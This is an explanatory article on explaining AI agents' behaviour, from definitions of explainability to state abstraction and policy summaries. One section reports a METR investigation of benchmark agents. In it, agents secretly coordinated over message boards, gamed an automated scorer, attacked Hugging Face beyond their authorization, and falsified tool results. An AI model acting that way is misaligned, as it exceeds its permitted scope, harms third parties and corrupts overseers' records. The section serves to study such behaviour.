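# Explainability for agents: understanding results and interpreting internal mechanisms

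## What counts as explaining an agent

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. Examples include a thermostat, a warehouse robot, and a language model that browses the web and edits files for its user. Explaining an agent means helping people understand why it does what it does. Researchers have worked on this for more than forty years, beginning with expert systems, which applied hand-written rules to problems such as medical diagnosis. Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020) recount in *Machine Reasoning Explainability* that the earliest of these programs explained a decision by listing the inference rules that led to it. Critics objected that the lists left out the system's general goals and its strategy for solving the problem. Disagreement about what an explanation must contain therefore goes back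 at least to these early programs.

Molina (2026), in *What Is an Intelligent System?*, illustrates an agent with a self-driving car. A passenger asks it to drive to the airport. Cameras, GPS and laser sensors supply observations of the road, the car responds by steering, accelerating or braking, and each movement changes what the sensors pick up next. The car's policy is the rule that turns its observations so far into its next action, and is often a trained neural network. A trajectory is the sequence of states, observations and actions over one trip. A result is anything the car does or brings about that someone can see from outside. Results include a single touch of the brake, the choice of the motorway over the coast road, the whole trip, and a tendency to take left turns slowly that shows up only over a thousand trips.

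The passenger's request, "Take me to the airport", is much more abstract than the long series of small pedal and wheel movements the car must make to fulfill it. Molina calls this difference the abstraction gap. A thermostat's gap is narrow because a request to hold the room at 21 °C translates directly into comparing the measured temperature with the target. The car's gap is wide, and most of what puzzles people about the car happens between the request and those movements.

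Suppose the car brakes beside a parked van on an otherwise empty street. The passenger may want to know what the car does and when. Does it always brake here, or only in rain or beside parked vans? Would it have kept its speed if the van had not been there? Anyone who can watch enough trips, or move the van and try again, can answer these questions without examining the software. An engineer may want to know how the car works inside, including which signals in the network rose as the van came into view, what those signals stand for, and how they led to the brake command. That requires access to the network's weights (the numbers set during training) and activations (the numbers it computes from each input).

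A person can have either answer without the other. A commuter who has ridden in the car for a year may predict its braking well without knowing anything about neural networks, while an engineer who has traced one signal from camera to brake may have no idea what the car does in fog. A single short rule gives both answers only in something like the thermostat. Agents built on large language models read and produce text, so people can also question them in plain language. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) counts this questioning among the ways to get evidence about an agent, and distinguishes evidence from the agent's exterior, its internals and its surrounding environment.

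### Definitions in use

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on classifiers, programs that sort an input into a category. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method for explaining single predictions of any classifier. The paper defines explaining a prediction as presenting text or images that give "qualitative understanding" of how the parts of the input relate to the prediction. In its example, a model predicts flu, and LIME gives the doctor a short list of symptoms in which sneezing and headache count towards flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The doctor can then compare the list with medical knowledge. The definition doesn't require looking inside the model, and LIME treats the model as a black box.

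A second example from the same paper shows why such an understanding is useful. A classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism scored 94% on held-out data. The explanations showed that it relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Someone who knows this can predict that the classifier will have trouble with posts from other sources, which its accuracy gave no reason to expect.

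Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, bring the matter to agents and move the definition from the artifact to the person. Explainability is for them the user's ability to understand the agent's logic. They write it as a formula:

E = I(L(R × F, T))

L is the algorithm the agent has learned from training records R, each with values for features F, to predict targets T. I is an interpretation, a function that returns a representation of the logic in L. E is the explanation, meaning the understanding the user reaches through I. Rosenfeld and Richardson reserve "interpretability" and "transparency" for descriptions of the agent's logic and "explainability" for what the user gets from them. They note that two users can therefore reach different E from the same I. The formula is limited for agents because it describes a learner that maps records to targets,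 while the self-driving car also changes its own next input every time it acts, so E doesn't cover a whole trip.

Molina's definition fits a trip better. Molina defines an explanation as a description, generated by the agent, from which the user can understand "what the agent relied on to produce the result". The result may be a diagnosis, a recommendation or the braking of a vehicle. The definition is narrower than it needs to be, because an outside analyst who has studied the car's trips can also explain its braking, perhaps better than the car's own display does.

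Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, distinguishes interpretable models from explainable ones differently. In a 2019 passage quoted in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), she counts a model as interpretable if its builders have constrained its form so that it is useful to someone or respects known structure in the domain. An example would be a loan model in which extra debt can never improve an applicant's chances. An explainable model, for Rudin, involves "a second (posthoc) model" created to explain a black box, with the risk that the second model may not match the first.

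### Where the words conflict

These definitions already give "explainability" and "interpretability" different meanings, and the wider literature uses the terms even less consistently. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey, collects definitions that range from enough information to reconstruct why a system made a prediction to "everything" that makes AI more understandable to people. According to *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020), data scientists prefer "interpretability" and most policy documents say "explainability"; the paper itself treats them as synonyms. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) uses "interpretability" for how comprehensible an agent's reasoning, decisions or behaviour are to people, which covers nearly everything. Even Ribeiro and colleagues add to the confusion by requiring explanations themselves to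 be "interpretable", by which they mean readable.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes "explanation" from "interpretation", and uses the words in almost the opposite way from much technical writing. In a report published by NIST, Broniatowski argues from experimental psychology that people form two kinds of mental representation of a model's output. An explanation describes the mechanism that produced the output, usually in technical detail. An interpretation gives the output's meaning in context, in a simple form that a person can use to make a decision. In the report's example of a lit "check engine" light, the explanation is that the car's programming detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

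NIST adopted the same split in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as the meaning of a system's output given the system's purpose. In the chapter's terms, explainability answers "how" a system made a decision and interpretability answers "why". *Explain To Decide* (2023), an academic review of AI-assisted decision making, also has interpretability answer "why", by relating inputs to outputs, and explainability answer "how", by describing internal procedures.

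That wording still stands, though the web edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) carries a notice that a revision is in progress. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Those instructions don't affect the definitions of explainability and interpretability.

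The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have published two relevant documents, whose definitions differ from NIST's and from each other's. Their technical report on testing AI-based systems (ISO/IEC, 2020) defines explainability as the "level of understanding how the AI-based system came up with a given result" and interpretability as the level of understanding how the underlying technology works. Their technical specification TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) is entirely about explainability. Its introduction notes "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and uses "explainability" as the umbrella term. The specification defines a system as explainable if it allows a particular group of people to "comprehend the reasons" for what it does. A note adds that explainability methods may enable interpretations as well as produce explanations.

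From here on, explainability means how far people can gain a qualitative understanding of an agent's results, and interpretability means how far they can understand its internal workings. These definitions are close to the 2020 ISO/IEC wording, although the phrase "how the system came up with a given result" could also cover a trace of the computation. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026), an applied paper on rating news sources, draws a similar distinction between a model's internal mechanics and the reasons for a specific output. This use of "interpretability" also matches the name of mechanistic interpretability, the research field that studies mechanisms. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes the field as explaining behaviour through weights, activations and the causal relations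 among them instead of through inputs and outputs alone.

| Source | Word for understanding results | Word for understanding mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Usage from here on | explainability | interpretability |
| ISO/IEC, 2020 report | explainability | interpretability |
| NIST | interpretability | explainability |
| *Explain To Decide* | interpretability | explainability |
| ISO/IEC, 2025 specification | explainability | explainability |
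| *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* | either | either |

NIST's terms do not correspond exactly to the ones used here. In the warning light example, Broniatowski treats the fact that the light comes on when fuel flow becomes irregular as part of the mechanism. But a driver could learn the same fact from outside by noticing when the light comes on, and at that level of detail it is a condition under which a result occurs. The advice to take the car to a mechanic goes beyond both, since it depends on what the driver wants from the car.

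Sources disagree in substance, not just wording, about whether an explanation has to be true of the agent. Molina's definition requires it, since a description can't show what the agent relied on if the agent relied on something else. Rosenfeld and Richardson separate out justification, which they define as an argument that a decision is correct and which need not be connected to how the agent reached it. Under the ISO/IEC draft of TS 6254, an explanation may express either a rationale (the information behind the system's decision) or a justification (information sufficient for choosing that decision, whether or not it played any part).

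A justification may settle whether an agent's action was acceptable, but it doesn't help anyone understand when the agent acts that way. Suppose the car on the empty street braked because its network responded to a shadow. "A child could have run out from behind the van" justifies the braking, but someone who takes it for the reason will expect the car to brake beside every parked van. They will be wrong on a cloudy day, when there is no shadow.

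### What "qualitative" asks for

Qualitative understanding of an agent is more than a feeling of familiarity with it but less than a full numerical description. At the least, it means knowing which factors push towards a result and which push against it, as sneezing pushes towards a diagnosis of flu. It also means knowing the circumstances in which those factors have these effects, and being able to say what the agent would have done if something had been different.

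Molina's loan example includes a direction, a condition and a what-if. A system denies a loan because the applicant's debt level of 65% exceeds the lender's limit of 40% and monthly income falls below 2,000 euros. The direction is that debt counts against the applicant. The condition is that debt exceeds the limit and income is low. The what-if is that the system would have approved the loan at a debt level of 35%. Someone who knows only that debt was "the most important factor" cannot tell whether paying off a little debt would have helped.

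People most easily go wrong about the conditions under which an explanation holds, because the direction of an effect in one situation may not hold in another. Ribeiro and colleagues ask that explanations from their own method match the model near the case being explained, and they warn that features that matter across all cases may not matter near that one, and vice versa. For the car, "it slows beside vans" may be true on narrow streets but false on motorways, and people can easily apply it too widely if the explanation leaves out where it holds.

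Čyras and colleagues sort explanations by the question each one answers. Attributive explanations answer why the system reached an outcome. Contrastive explanations answer why it did not reach a different one, or what would happen with different information. Actionable explanations answer how someone could modify the system to get a better outcome from the same information. Their running example is a group of agents managing a telecommunications network in which delay must never exceed 25 milliseconds. One agent predicts delay about twenty minutes ahead, another finds the likely cause, a third searches for a new configuration and a fourth plans the change. An operator might ask which measurements led to the prediction. If the search finds no configuration, a good answer names the constraints that cannot all be met and suggests one to relax, such as the limit on the number of hops between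 machines. Čyras and colleagues found mostly attributive and contrastive explanations, and few actionable ones, in the reasoning systems they surveyed.

An explanation also needs to be brief enough for its audience to understand. In principle, anyone can inspect every weight in a linear model, which is a sum of weighted features. But Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute, no user can reasonably be expected to comprehend why the model made its prediction. Broniatowski's psychological explanation is that people tend to decide based on a "gist", a simple representation that keeps the distinctions they need. Someone planning a day at the beach gets more use from knowing whether there is essentially no chance of rain or some chance than from a probability distribution over hourly rainfall. A meteorologist might use the coefficients of the same forecasting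 model to identify an approaching cold front and choose another outing. How much detail an explanation can include and still be understood therefore depends on the person, so a claim that an agent is explainable is incomplete unless it specifies the audience.

None of these demands involves the agent's internal structure. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, uses a separate term, "understandability", for the characteristic of a model that lets a person grasp its function without an account of its internal structure. Explainability means very nearly the same thing here.

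### Checking whether a person understands

Asking people whether they understand is a poor test, since a fluent account can leave them confident and mistaken. Molina lists several measures an outside evaluator can use, including how compact the explanation is, how far users trust it, and how accurately they predict the agent's behaviour. Of these, only prediction directly tests understanding, because a false story about the car's braking could still be compact, and users might trust it.

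A prediction test is simple to set up. People read the explanation and predict what the agent will do in situations the explanation did not mention, and researchers compare those predictions with what the agent does. The score means little unless people who saw the explanation do better than people who did not, because some behavior is easy to predict without an explanation, such as that of a car that stops at nearly every red light. The test should also include situations in which the agent does something unusual, because people can predict ordinary ones from general knowledge of driving.

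What-if questions are harder to answer correctly by luck. The evaluator takes a case the person has seen, changes one condition, such as removing the van from the street or moving the scene to noon, and asks whether the result changes. With a loan model, the evaluator checks the answer by running the model again. With an agent, the evaluator also has to specify how much of the agent's later behavior the question covers. If the car does not brake beside the van, it reaches the next junction sooner and meets different traffic, and everything after that may differ. A person may be able to say what the car would have done in the next second but not on the rest of the trip, so a test should record which of these it measured.

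A person can predict a system's output correctly without understanding the system. The ISO/IEC draft defines simulatability as people's ability to apply the given criteria in their heads and obtain the system's output. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) objects that someone can replicate a process without understanding it, citing the Chinese room thought experiment, in which a person who doesn't know Chinese produces apt Chinese sentences by following a rule book. Similarly, a clerk with forty pages of lending rules and enough time will reproduce every decision, perhaps without noticing that debt counts against the applicant. As a remedy, the paper proposes a dialogue in which a questioner, such as a machine, questions the person at the level of detail that matters. The clerk would have to say, without the rule book, whether debt helps or hurts an applicant, when it stops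 mattering, and what would have reversed the last refusal.

People may fail these tests because they misread a correct explanation or because they correctly followed a wrong one. To tell which, an evaluator can work out what the explanation implies for each case and compare that with what the agent does. Behavioural faithfulness means that the two agree on the cases that matter. Explanatory faithfulness is a separate property, which requires the explanation's steps to match the steps of the agent's internal computation. Molina leaves that judgement to developers, who know the system's internal processes. A passenger can discover that an explanation predicts the car's braking badly, but if it predicts the braking well, the passenger still can't tell from watching the car whether it describes the network.

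## How the scale and grain of observation set the question

A passenger watching one trip and an analyst with a year of trip logs can ask different questions about the same car because their observations differ in scale and grain. Scale is how much a person observes at once: a single step, a whole run, or a population of runs. Grain is how finely they record what they observe, that is, which differences they keep and which they merge. Scale and grain can vary independently. A log of one second of driving may include every camera pixel, while a log of a million trips may include only each trip's start and end times.

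### Step, run and population

Suppose a robot carries medicine from a hospital's pharmacy to its wards. It can take a short corridor or a long one that passes its charger. Someone watching a single step can ask why the robot turned left at the junction. Someone watching a whole run can ask why the delivery took nine minutes instead of six, or how the robot got round a blocked door. Someone watching a thousand runs can ask why the robot takes the long corridor on 30% of its trips. Nobody could ask that after watching one trip, however closely, because the robot takes only one of the corridors on each trip.

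Moving to a larger scale also removes questions. Averaging a thousand runs hides the robot's two-second pause outside one ward on a Tuesday. Other questions stop making sense. Bergstra (2012), in *Decision Taking versus Action Determination*, gives the example that a household can be short of money, but it makes much less sense to say that a whole economy is short of money in the same way. Similarly, we can ask why one delivery was late, but for a thousand deliveries we can only ask about the rate of lateness, which may have a quite different cause from any one delay.

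Bergstra also describes the control of a software agent as spread over several scales. The lowest scale consists of hardware controls that the software cannot reach. Simple programmed rules come next, then explicit reasoning, then dealings with other agents. At another scale, a human engineer decides where to deploy the software. If a hardware cut-off stops the robot, someone who studies only its policy won't find the reason.

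Chen (2013), in *A theoretical framework for conducting multi-level studies of complex social systems*, argues that in complex systems, understanding every step does not guarantee understanding the population. Chen studies agent-based models, simulations in which many simple agents follow set rules and affect one another. For example, rules of attraction and repulsion between agents may produce segregated regions only if the initial diversity of the agents passes some threshold. Someone who knows all the rules can still have to run the simulation to find out whether the regions form, and seeing only the segregated map is not enough to know the rules. Chen also points out that when something happens in half of real cases, about half of the simulated runs should show it, so one run that reproduces it is weak evidence for the model.

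### Grain as a map

A function φ can express the grain of a record exactly. It maps a set S of fine states, each a full description of the agent and its surroundings at one moment, to a smaller set Z of coarse states. Two fine states s and s′ look the same in the record whenever φ(s) = φ(s′). *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) illustrates such a map with a room containing dishes. The map keeps where the dishes are and how dirty they are, but omits the wallpaper.

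Researchers who build agents choose φ for different purposes. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) describes a range of choices, from coarse states that keep enough to reconstruct the original observation to ones that keep only what matters for choosing actions well, for example by merging all states that share the same best action. People who want to explain an agent face the same choice, but they also want to account for the coarse record in coarse terms, without constantly appealing to details it leaves out.

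Lumpability is the condition that makes this possible. For every action a and every coarse state z, it requires that

P(φ(next state) = z | s, a) = P(φ(next state) = z | s′, a) whenever φ(s) = φ(s′)

The next coarse state must depend only on the present coarse state and the action, not on the detail that φ merged. If it also depends on that detail, two situations that look identical in the record can lead to different futures, and nobody can say why from the record alone.

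*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) traces the idea to Kemeny and Snell's 1960 work on Markov chains, which are random processes whose next state depends only on the present one. Lumpable chains keep that property when coarse-graining merges their states. Bisimulation, a standard tool in reinforcement learning (training an agent by numerical rewards), extends lumpability to include actions and requires merged states to yield the same immediate reward.

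*Software in the natural world* (2024) likens self-contained coarse levels to software. As long as the machine works, a programmer can explain why a program printed the wrong total without mentioning voltages, because they would add nothing to the explanation. The paper proves that a process has such levels exactly when its causal states are strongly lumpable. A causal state is the set of all histories that lead to the same forecast.

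To explain an agent's choices, the record must also meet a second condition, which applies to the policy. The agent must choose each action with the same probability in any two states that the record merges. The first condition does not guarantee this. Once the robot has chosen the long corridor, it will be in the long corridor, whatever else is true of it. A record of corridors alone therefore predicts the effects of each action perfectly but does not explain why the robot chose that action.

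A record can meet the conditions without being useful. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns that a learning system trained only to predict its own next coarse state can end up mapping every state to zero, which makes its predictions trivially correct. A record that keeps every state separate also meets the conditions. An observer therefore has to start from the result they want explained, keep the differences that make up that result, and check whether the record can account for them.

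How strict the check should be depends on the question. The same 2021 paper calls bisimulation very restrictive because the condition has to hold under any policy. Predicting what the robot normally does only requires the condition to hold for the actions it normally takes. But if the question is what would have happened had the robot taken the short corridor on a low battery, the condition has to hold for that action, even if the robot has never taken it.

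### A delivery robot and its charger

The hospital's log at first lists only the corridor for each trip, with 30% long and 70% short. Entropy, measured in bits, gives the uncertainty about a choice before anyone sees it. A fair coin toss has 1 bit. For the robot,

−0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.7 log₂ 0.7 ≈ 0.88 bits

so to someone who takes each trip separately the choice looks almost as random as a coin toss. They might conclude that the designers built in some randomness, perhaps to spread wear on the floors.

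Now suppose the log also records whether the battery is low at the start of each trip, and it turns out to be low on exactly the trips where the robot takes the long corridor. This one extra bit per trip removes all 0.88 bits of apparent randomness in the choice of corridor. It also supplies a condition (battery low), a direction (low charge favours the long corridor) and a what-if (with more charge, the robot would have taken the short one). To confirm the what-if, someone would have to change the charge and watch which corridor the robot takes, since a perfect match in a log could still have another cause.

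Suppose instead that the hospital adds the exact departure time, to the millisecond, and leaves out the battery. Each departure time in the log then has exactly one corridor beside it, so the remaining uncertainty is again zero. But no departure time will recur, so a record this fine only lists the corridors of past trips and can't help predict the corridor for tomorrow's first trip.

The battery bit is the right grain for explaining why the robot took this corridor, but it is too coarse for predicting which corridor it will take next. Suppose a charge lasts for two short trips with probability 2/3 and three with probability 1/3, so 30% of all trips are long. After a trip that began with the battery not low, the next trip is long with probability 3/7 (about 43%). The bit merges a nearly full battery with one that is about to run low, and these lead to different next states, so lumpability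 fails. On average, 0.69 bits of uncertainty remain about the next corridor. If the log records how many short trips the battery can still cover, the uncertainty falls to zero.

An observer who can't see the battery may still predict the robot's next corridor fairly well from its past ones. The robot never takes the long corridor on either of the two trips after a charge, and it always takes it after three short trips in a row. An observer who uses the whole history of corridors has only about 0.28 bits of uncertainty left about the next one. They might then explain the robot's behavior by saying that it counts its short trips. That explanation would work until the robot stood idle over a weekend with its battery draining. Formal results often avoid this problem by assumption. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* notes, for example, that the standard definition of bisimulation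 assumes the agent observes the full state.

### Merging and unfolding time

Records can merge different moments as well as different states. In reinforcement learning, an agent often chooses actions using a value function, which adds up the rewards expected after an action and gives later rewards less weight. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 9 now and a reward of 10 one step later both contribute 9. The agent may need only the total to choose between actions, but a person who sees only the total can't tell whether the agent is heading for a smaller reward now or a larger one later.

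Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, unfold the total again. For an action a in state s, they define the expected future outcome O at step h as the average of some chosen quantity h steps later, if the agent follows its policy after a. The value of the action is then

Q(s, a) = O₀ + γO₁ + γ²O₂ + …

The chosen quantity can be the reward or an event, such as refuelling. For an event, O is the probability that it happens at that step. An explanation can't show infinitely many steps, so it stops at some horizon H. For quantities between −1 and 1, the omitted steps add at most γ^H/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and H = 30, that is about 0.42 out of a possible total of 10.

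The method estimates these averages by learning the expected total up to each horizon and subtracting each total from the next. It can learn from runs in which the agent did something other than what its policy recommends, so it can also describe what would follow an action the agent rejected. A person can then compare that future with the one expected from the chosen action. Ruggeri and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method that displayed only the most likely future, which can omit much of what might happen in an unpredictable environment.

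One test of the method used a simulated taxi. The taxi earns 10 points for picking up a passenger and 20 for dropping them off, loses 1 point per move, and loses 100 if it runs out of fuel. Each move uses one unit of fuel, including the one in ten that fails because of traffic. Two cases differed only in fuel. With 10 units, the taxi would most likely pick up the passenger at step 4 or 5 and drop them off around step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it would most likely refuel first, somewhere between steps 4 and 12, and pick up the passenger only from about step 18. The step-by-step view reveals a threshold in the policy between 9 and 10 units. A record that merged the two as "about half full" would have made the taxi's detours look random, as the corridor log did for the robot.

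In another case, Ruggeri and colleagues compared the taxi's chosen move, south, with a move east. Going south led to a likely pickup at step 2 and drop-off at step 7, with about a 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. Going east meant refuelling first. The risk of running out of fuel was similar on both routes. The taxi chose south because the eastern trip was longer and included the cost of refuelling. Someone told only that south had the higher value might have assumed it was safer.

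How far to trust these charts depends on whether one looks at the average error or the largest errors. Ruggeri and colleagues compared the learned probabilities with exact ones, using states from 10,000 simulated episodes and repeating the evaluation ten times. The mean squared errors were at most about 0.0006, which corresponds to a typical error of two or three percentage points. The largest single errors ranged from 0.12 to 0.28, depending on the event, for actions the taxi chose, but reached 0.78 for actions it rejected, enough to present a likely event as an unlikely one. Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the explanations are reliable and trustworthy, which is fair on average but too strong for an individual comparison with a rejected action. They also did not test whether people who saw the charts could predict the taxi better than people who had not.

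Each probability in the charts is an average over all possible runs at one step, so a chart with some refuelling at step 6 and some drop-offs at step 10 does not show whether both happen in the same run. In the 10-unit case they mostly do not, because the taxi refuels when it meets traffic early, but a reader has to work that out from knowledge of the task.

### Levels of description and the observer's resolution

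Two people can watch the same runs at the same grain and still want different kinds of answer. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of understanding an information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how it represents its inputs and outputs and the procedure that turns one into the other. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure. In Marr's example, a cash register adds because addition is the right way to combine prices. It may add digit by digit with carrying, and it may use metal wheels or electronics to do so.

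At the computational level, the hospital robot computes a route that delivers the medicine without letting the battery run out. At the algorithmic level, it might compare the charge with a fixed threshold, search over possible routes, or run a trained network. At the implementational level, it runs any of these on chips and motors. The algorithmic and implementational levels belong to interpretability. The computational level overlaps with explainability but also includes why the task calls for such a route, which no log of the robot's trips contains. People who study a network also have to choose a grain within it, such as single neurons or larger patterns of activity.

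The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do, most fully in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). From the physical stance, a person predicts a system from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, they assume that it works as its designers intended. From the intentional stance, they treat it as having beliefs and goals and ask what it would be rational for it to do. Each stance requires less detail than the one before but carries a greater risk of error. Suppose the hospital moves the charger to the short corridor and updates the robot's map, but the old rule still sends the robot down the long corridor when the battery is low. Someone who attributes to the robot the goal of recharging will wrongly predict the short corridor, an error that knowing the rule would prevent.

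Dennett thought the coarser descriptions capture real patterns and are not just convenient. He imagined Martians who can use physics to predict every finger movement and sound a stockbroker makes while ordering shares. If they don't notice that countless other movements and sounds would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market, they have missed a real pattern. In terms of lumpability, the order is a coarse state that merges all these ways of placing it, and what the market does next does not depend on which one the stockbroker used.

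The observer's instruments also affect how many agents there appear to be. *Spacetimes with Semantics (II)* (Burgess, 2018) develops this point within promise theory, which describes systems as collections of independent parts that declare, or "promise", how they will behave. Burgess uses "agent" for any such part, even an atom. An observer who cannot resolve the parts within a whole sees one "super-agent". A water molecule, for example, is one agent at the molecular scale and three at the atomic scale. Similarly, an instrument that can only measure DNA cannot distinguish between a letter and a blood sample from the same person.

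Suppose the hospital has three robots and the nurses call them with a single button. The nurses see one delivery service and can ask why it is slow at noon. A technician who can tell the robots apart can ask why the second one waited for the third. Burgess defines coarse-graining as a many-to-one map that removes everything passing between the merged parts, so the nurses could not state the technician's question. To recover the detail, someone would have to keep a separate record of which part promised what, which Burgess calls a directory. *Quantitative Promise Theory* (Burgess, 2026) adds that every observation takes a finite time, so every description of a changing system is already coarse.

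Burgess allows an observer to draw a boundary around any collection of agents and treat it as a single agent, but some boundaries make for better explanations than others. If how quickly the next parcel arrives depends only on the length of the queue, the nurses can treat the three robots as one service without losing anything they care about. If it also depends on which robot is free, nurses who treat the robots as one service will sometimes see delays they can't explain.

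### Twelve hundred agents on one message board

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows what these choices mean for real agents. It reconstructs what happened after OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and eventually worked with more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's actions and written reasoning.

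A single transcript was enough to show what one agent thought it was doing. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. One wrote in its reasoning that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", so it recognized that Hugging Face was off limits. Another judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part.

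Neither transcript shows how typical it was, so METR had to look at the whole group. Of 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew, more than 90% joined in, which makes the agent that stayed out unusual. Among 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 21 in helping their peers, and many were counted under more than one motive. These counts are rough because AI agents did the sorting and METR did not have time to check it in detail.

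A single transcript was misleading on some questions. The transcript of the agent that started the main message board reliably shows what that agent believed about the board's origin, but it is poor evidence of how the board began. The agent saw others posting and concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment. METR found that the agent had not fully understood its part in inspiring them. It also did not know that a different group had been using another board for about five hours.

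Assignments raised a similar problem, because an agent's transcript might include a request from another agent but not where that request had come from. METR followed messages from writer to reader and identified one agent as a major coordinator, which sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator, often through intermediaries. Another agent, with a large budget left, agreed to end its own run early so that others could learn about the scorer. Its transcript contains its reasons, but only other records would show whether anyone learned anything, and METR ran out of time to find out.

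The investigators' understanding changed as their sample grew. They first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and they took "PHASEONE", a word that recurred in messages, for a stage of some joint project. From the fuller set they learned that it was an agent's name. They also confirmed that each name on the board usually belonged to one agent throughout, which they had been unsure about. OpenAI later estimated that the first set held only about 30% of the relevant activity. To check the fuller set, METR drew 100 messages at random, traced 93 to the exact action that produced them, and linked six more to a likely author.

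Collecting more transcripts did not make each one more reliable. Agents had falsified tool results in at least 96 of them, about 7%. The cases that METR noticed were small tests and easy to spot, but METR could have missed subtler ones.

The transcripts were also too coarse in time. They gave approximate start and end times for each run but none for individual actions, so nobody could tell from two transcripts which agent had acted first. METR estimated the missing times from moments when an agent happened to read a clock, filled in the steps between them, and checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Exact times are useless for explaining the hospital robot's corridors, because each time occurs only once. They helped here because the question was how an idea passed between agents, and an agent can only have copied what another had already posted.

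## Explaining behaviour from outside with summaries, goals and substitute models

METR's investigators relied on AI agents to sort their transcripts, and most people who want to understand an agent have less time than those investigators had. They can shorten the explanation of a whole policy by picking out a few moments to watch, naming a goal that would make the behaviour sensible, or building a simpler policy that makes the same choices. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by what they explain (a policy, a sequence of steps or a single action) and how they explain it. For policies, it lists 13 works that summarise behaviour with short sequences and 34 that build a substitute, half of them decision trees. Goal inference isn't among the survey's four ways of explaining a policy. It comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which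 also has other aims, such as getting machines to copy human experts.

None of the three approaches inspects the network's weights or activations. But the best-known methods for making summaries and substitute models use the agent's action values, Q(s, a), as well as recordings of its behaviour.

### Choosing moments to watch

Much of what an agent does is dull. A self-driving car may sit in traffic for an hour, and a person who watches it for that hour learns little about how it drives. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, describe an algorithm that takes a policy, its action values and a simulator, and returns a handful of short clips. It scores the importance of each state s by the gap between the best and the worst action available there:

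I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

A large gap means a wrong choice would leave the agent much worse off. In Amir and Amir's example, choosing between two city streets with similar arrival times matters little, but missing a motorway exit causes a long delay.

The algorithm runs the agent in simulation, scores each state as it comes up, and keeps the highest-scoring ones. In the experiments, each summary had five 40-step clips drawn from 50 simulated games. Each clip showed the steps leading up to an important state and the ten steps after it. Because the most important states may all look alike, Amir and Amir also tested a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. It compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one only if the new state scores higher, so a less important but different situation can stay in the summary.

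Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three Ms. Pac-Man agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, which scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the score hidden, and chose which agent should play for them, earning ten cents for each correct choice. With HIGHLIGHTS, the odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was statistically significant only when people compared the 400-game and 2,000-game agents. Clips from the start of play were especially misleading for the easiest pair, apparently because the best agent took more risks early on.

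In a second experiment, with 48 people, the summaries worked better than random clips for every pair of agents. For the hardest pair, the 200-game and 400-game agents, the odds of a correct choice were also about four times as high with the more varied summaries as with the basic ones. People often explained this choice by citing a clip in which ghosts caught the weaker agent.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their performance. In the first experiment, people chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips when comparing the 400-game and 2,000-game agents, but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers don't know what a summary has left out. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports a similar gap between performance and ratings in a study of 20 people who saw summaries of several agents working together. The new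 summaries helped them answer questions about how the agents coordinated, but they rated the summaries only slightly more complete than the baseline and no better on satisfaction or trustworthiness.

Picking the better of two players is also easier than predicting what either will do. Amir and Amir suggest using prediction as a measure in future studies.

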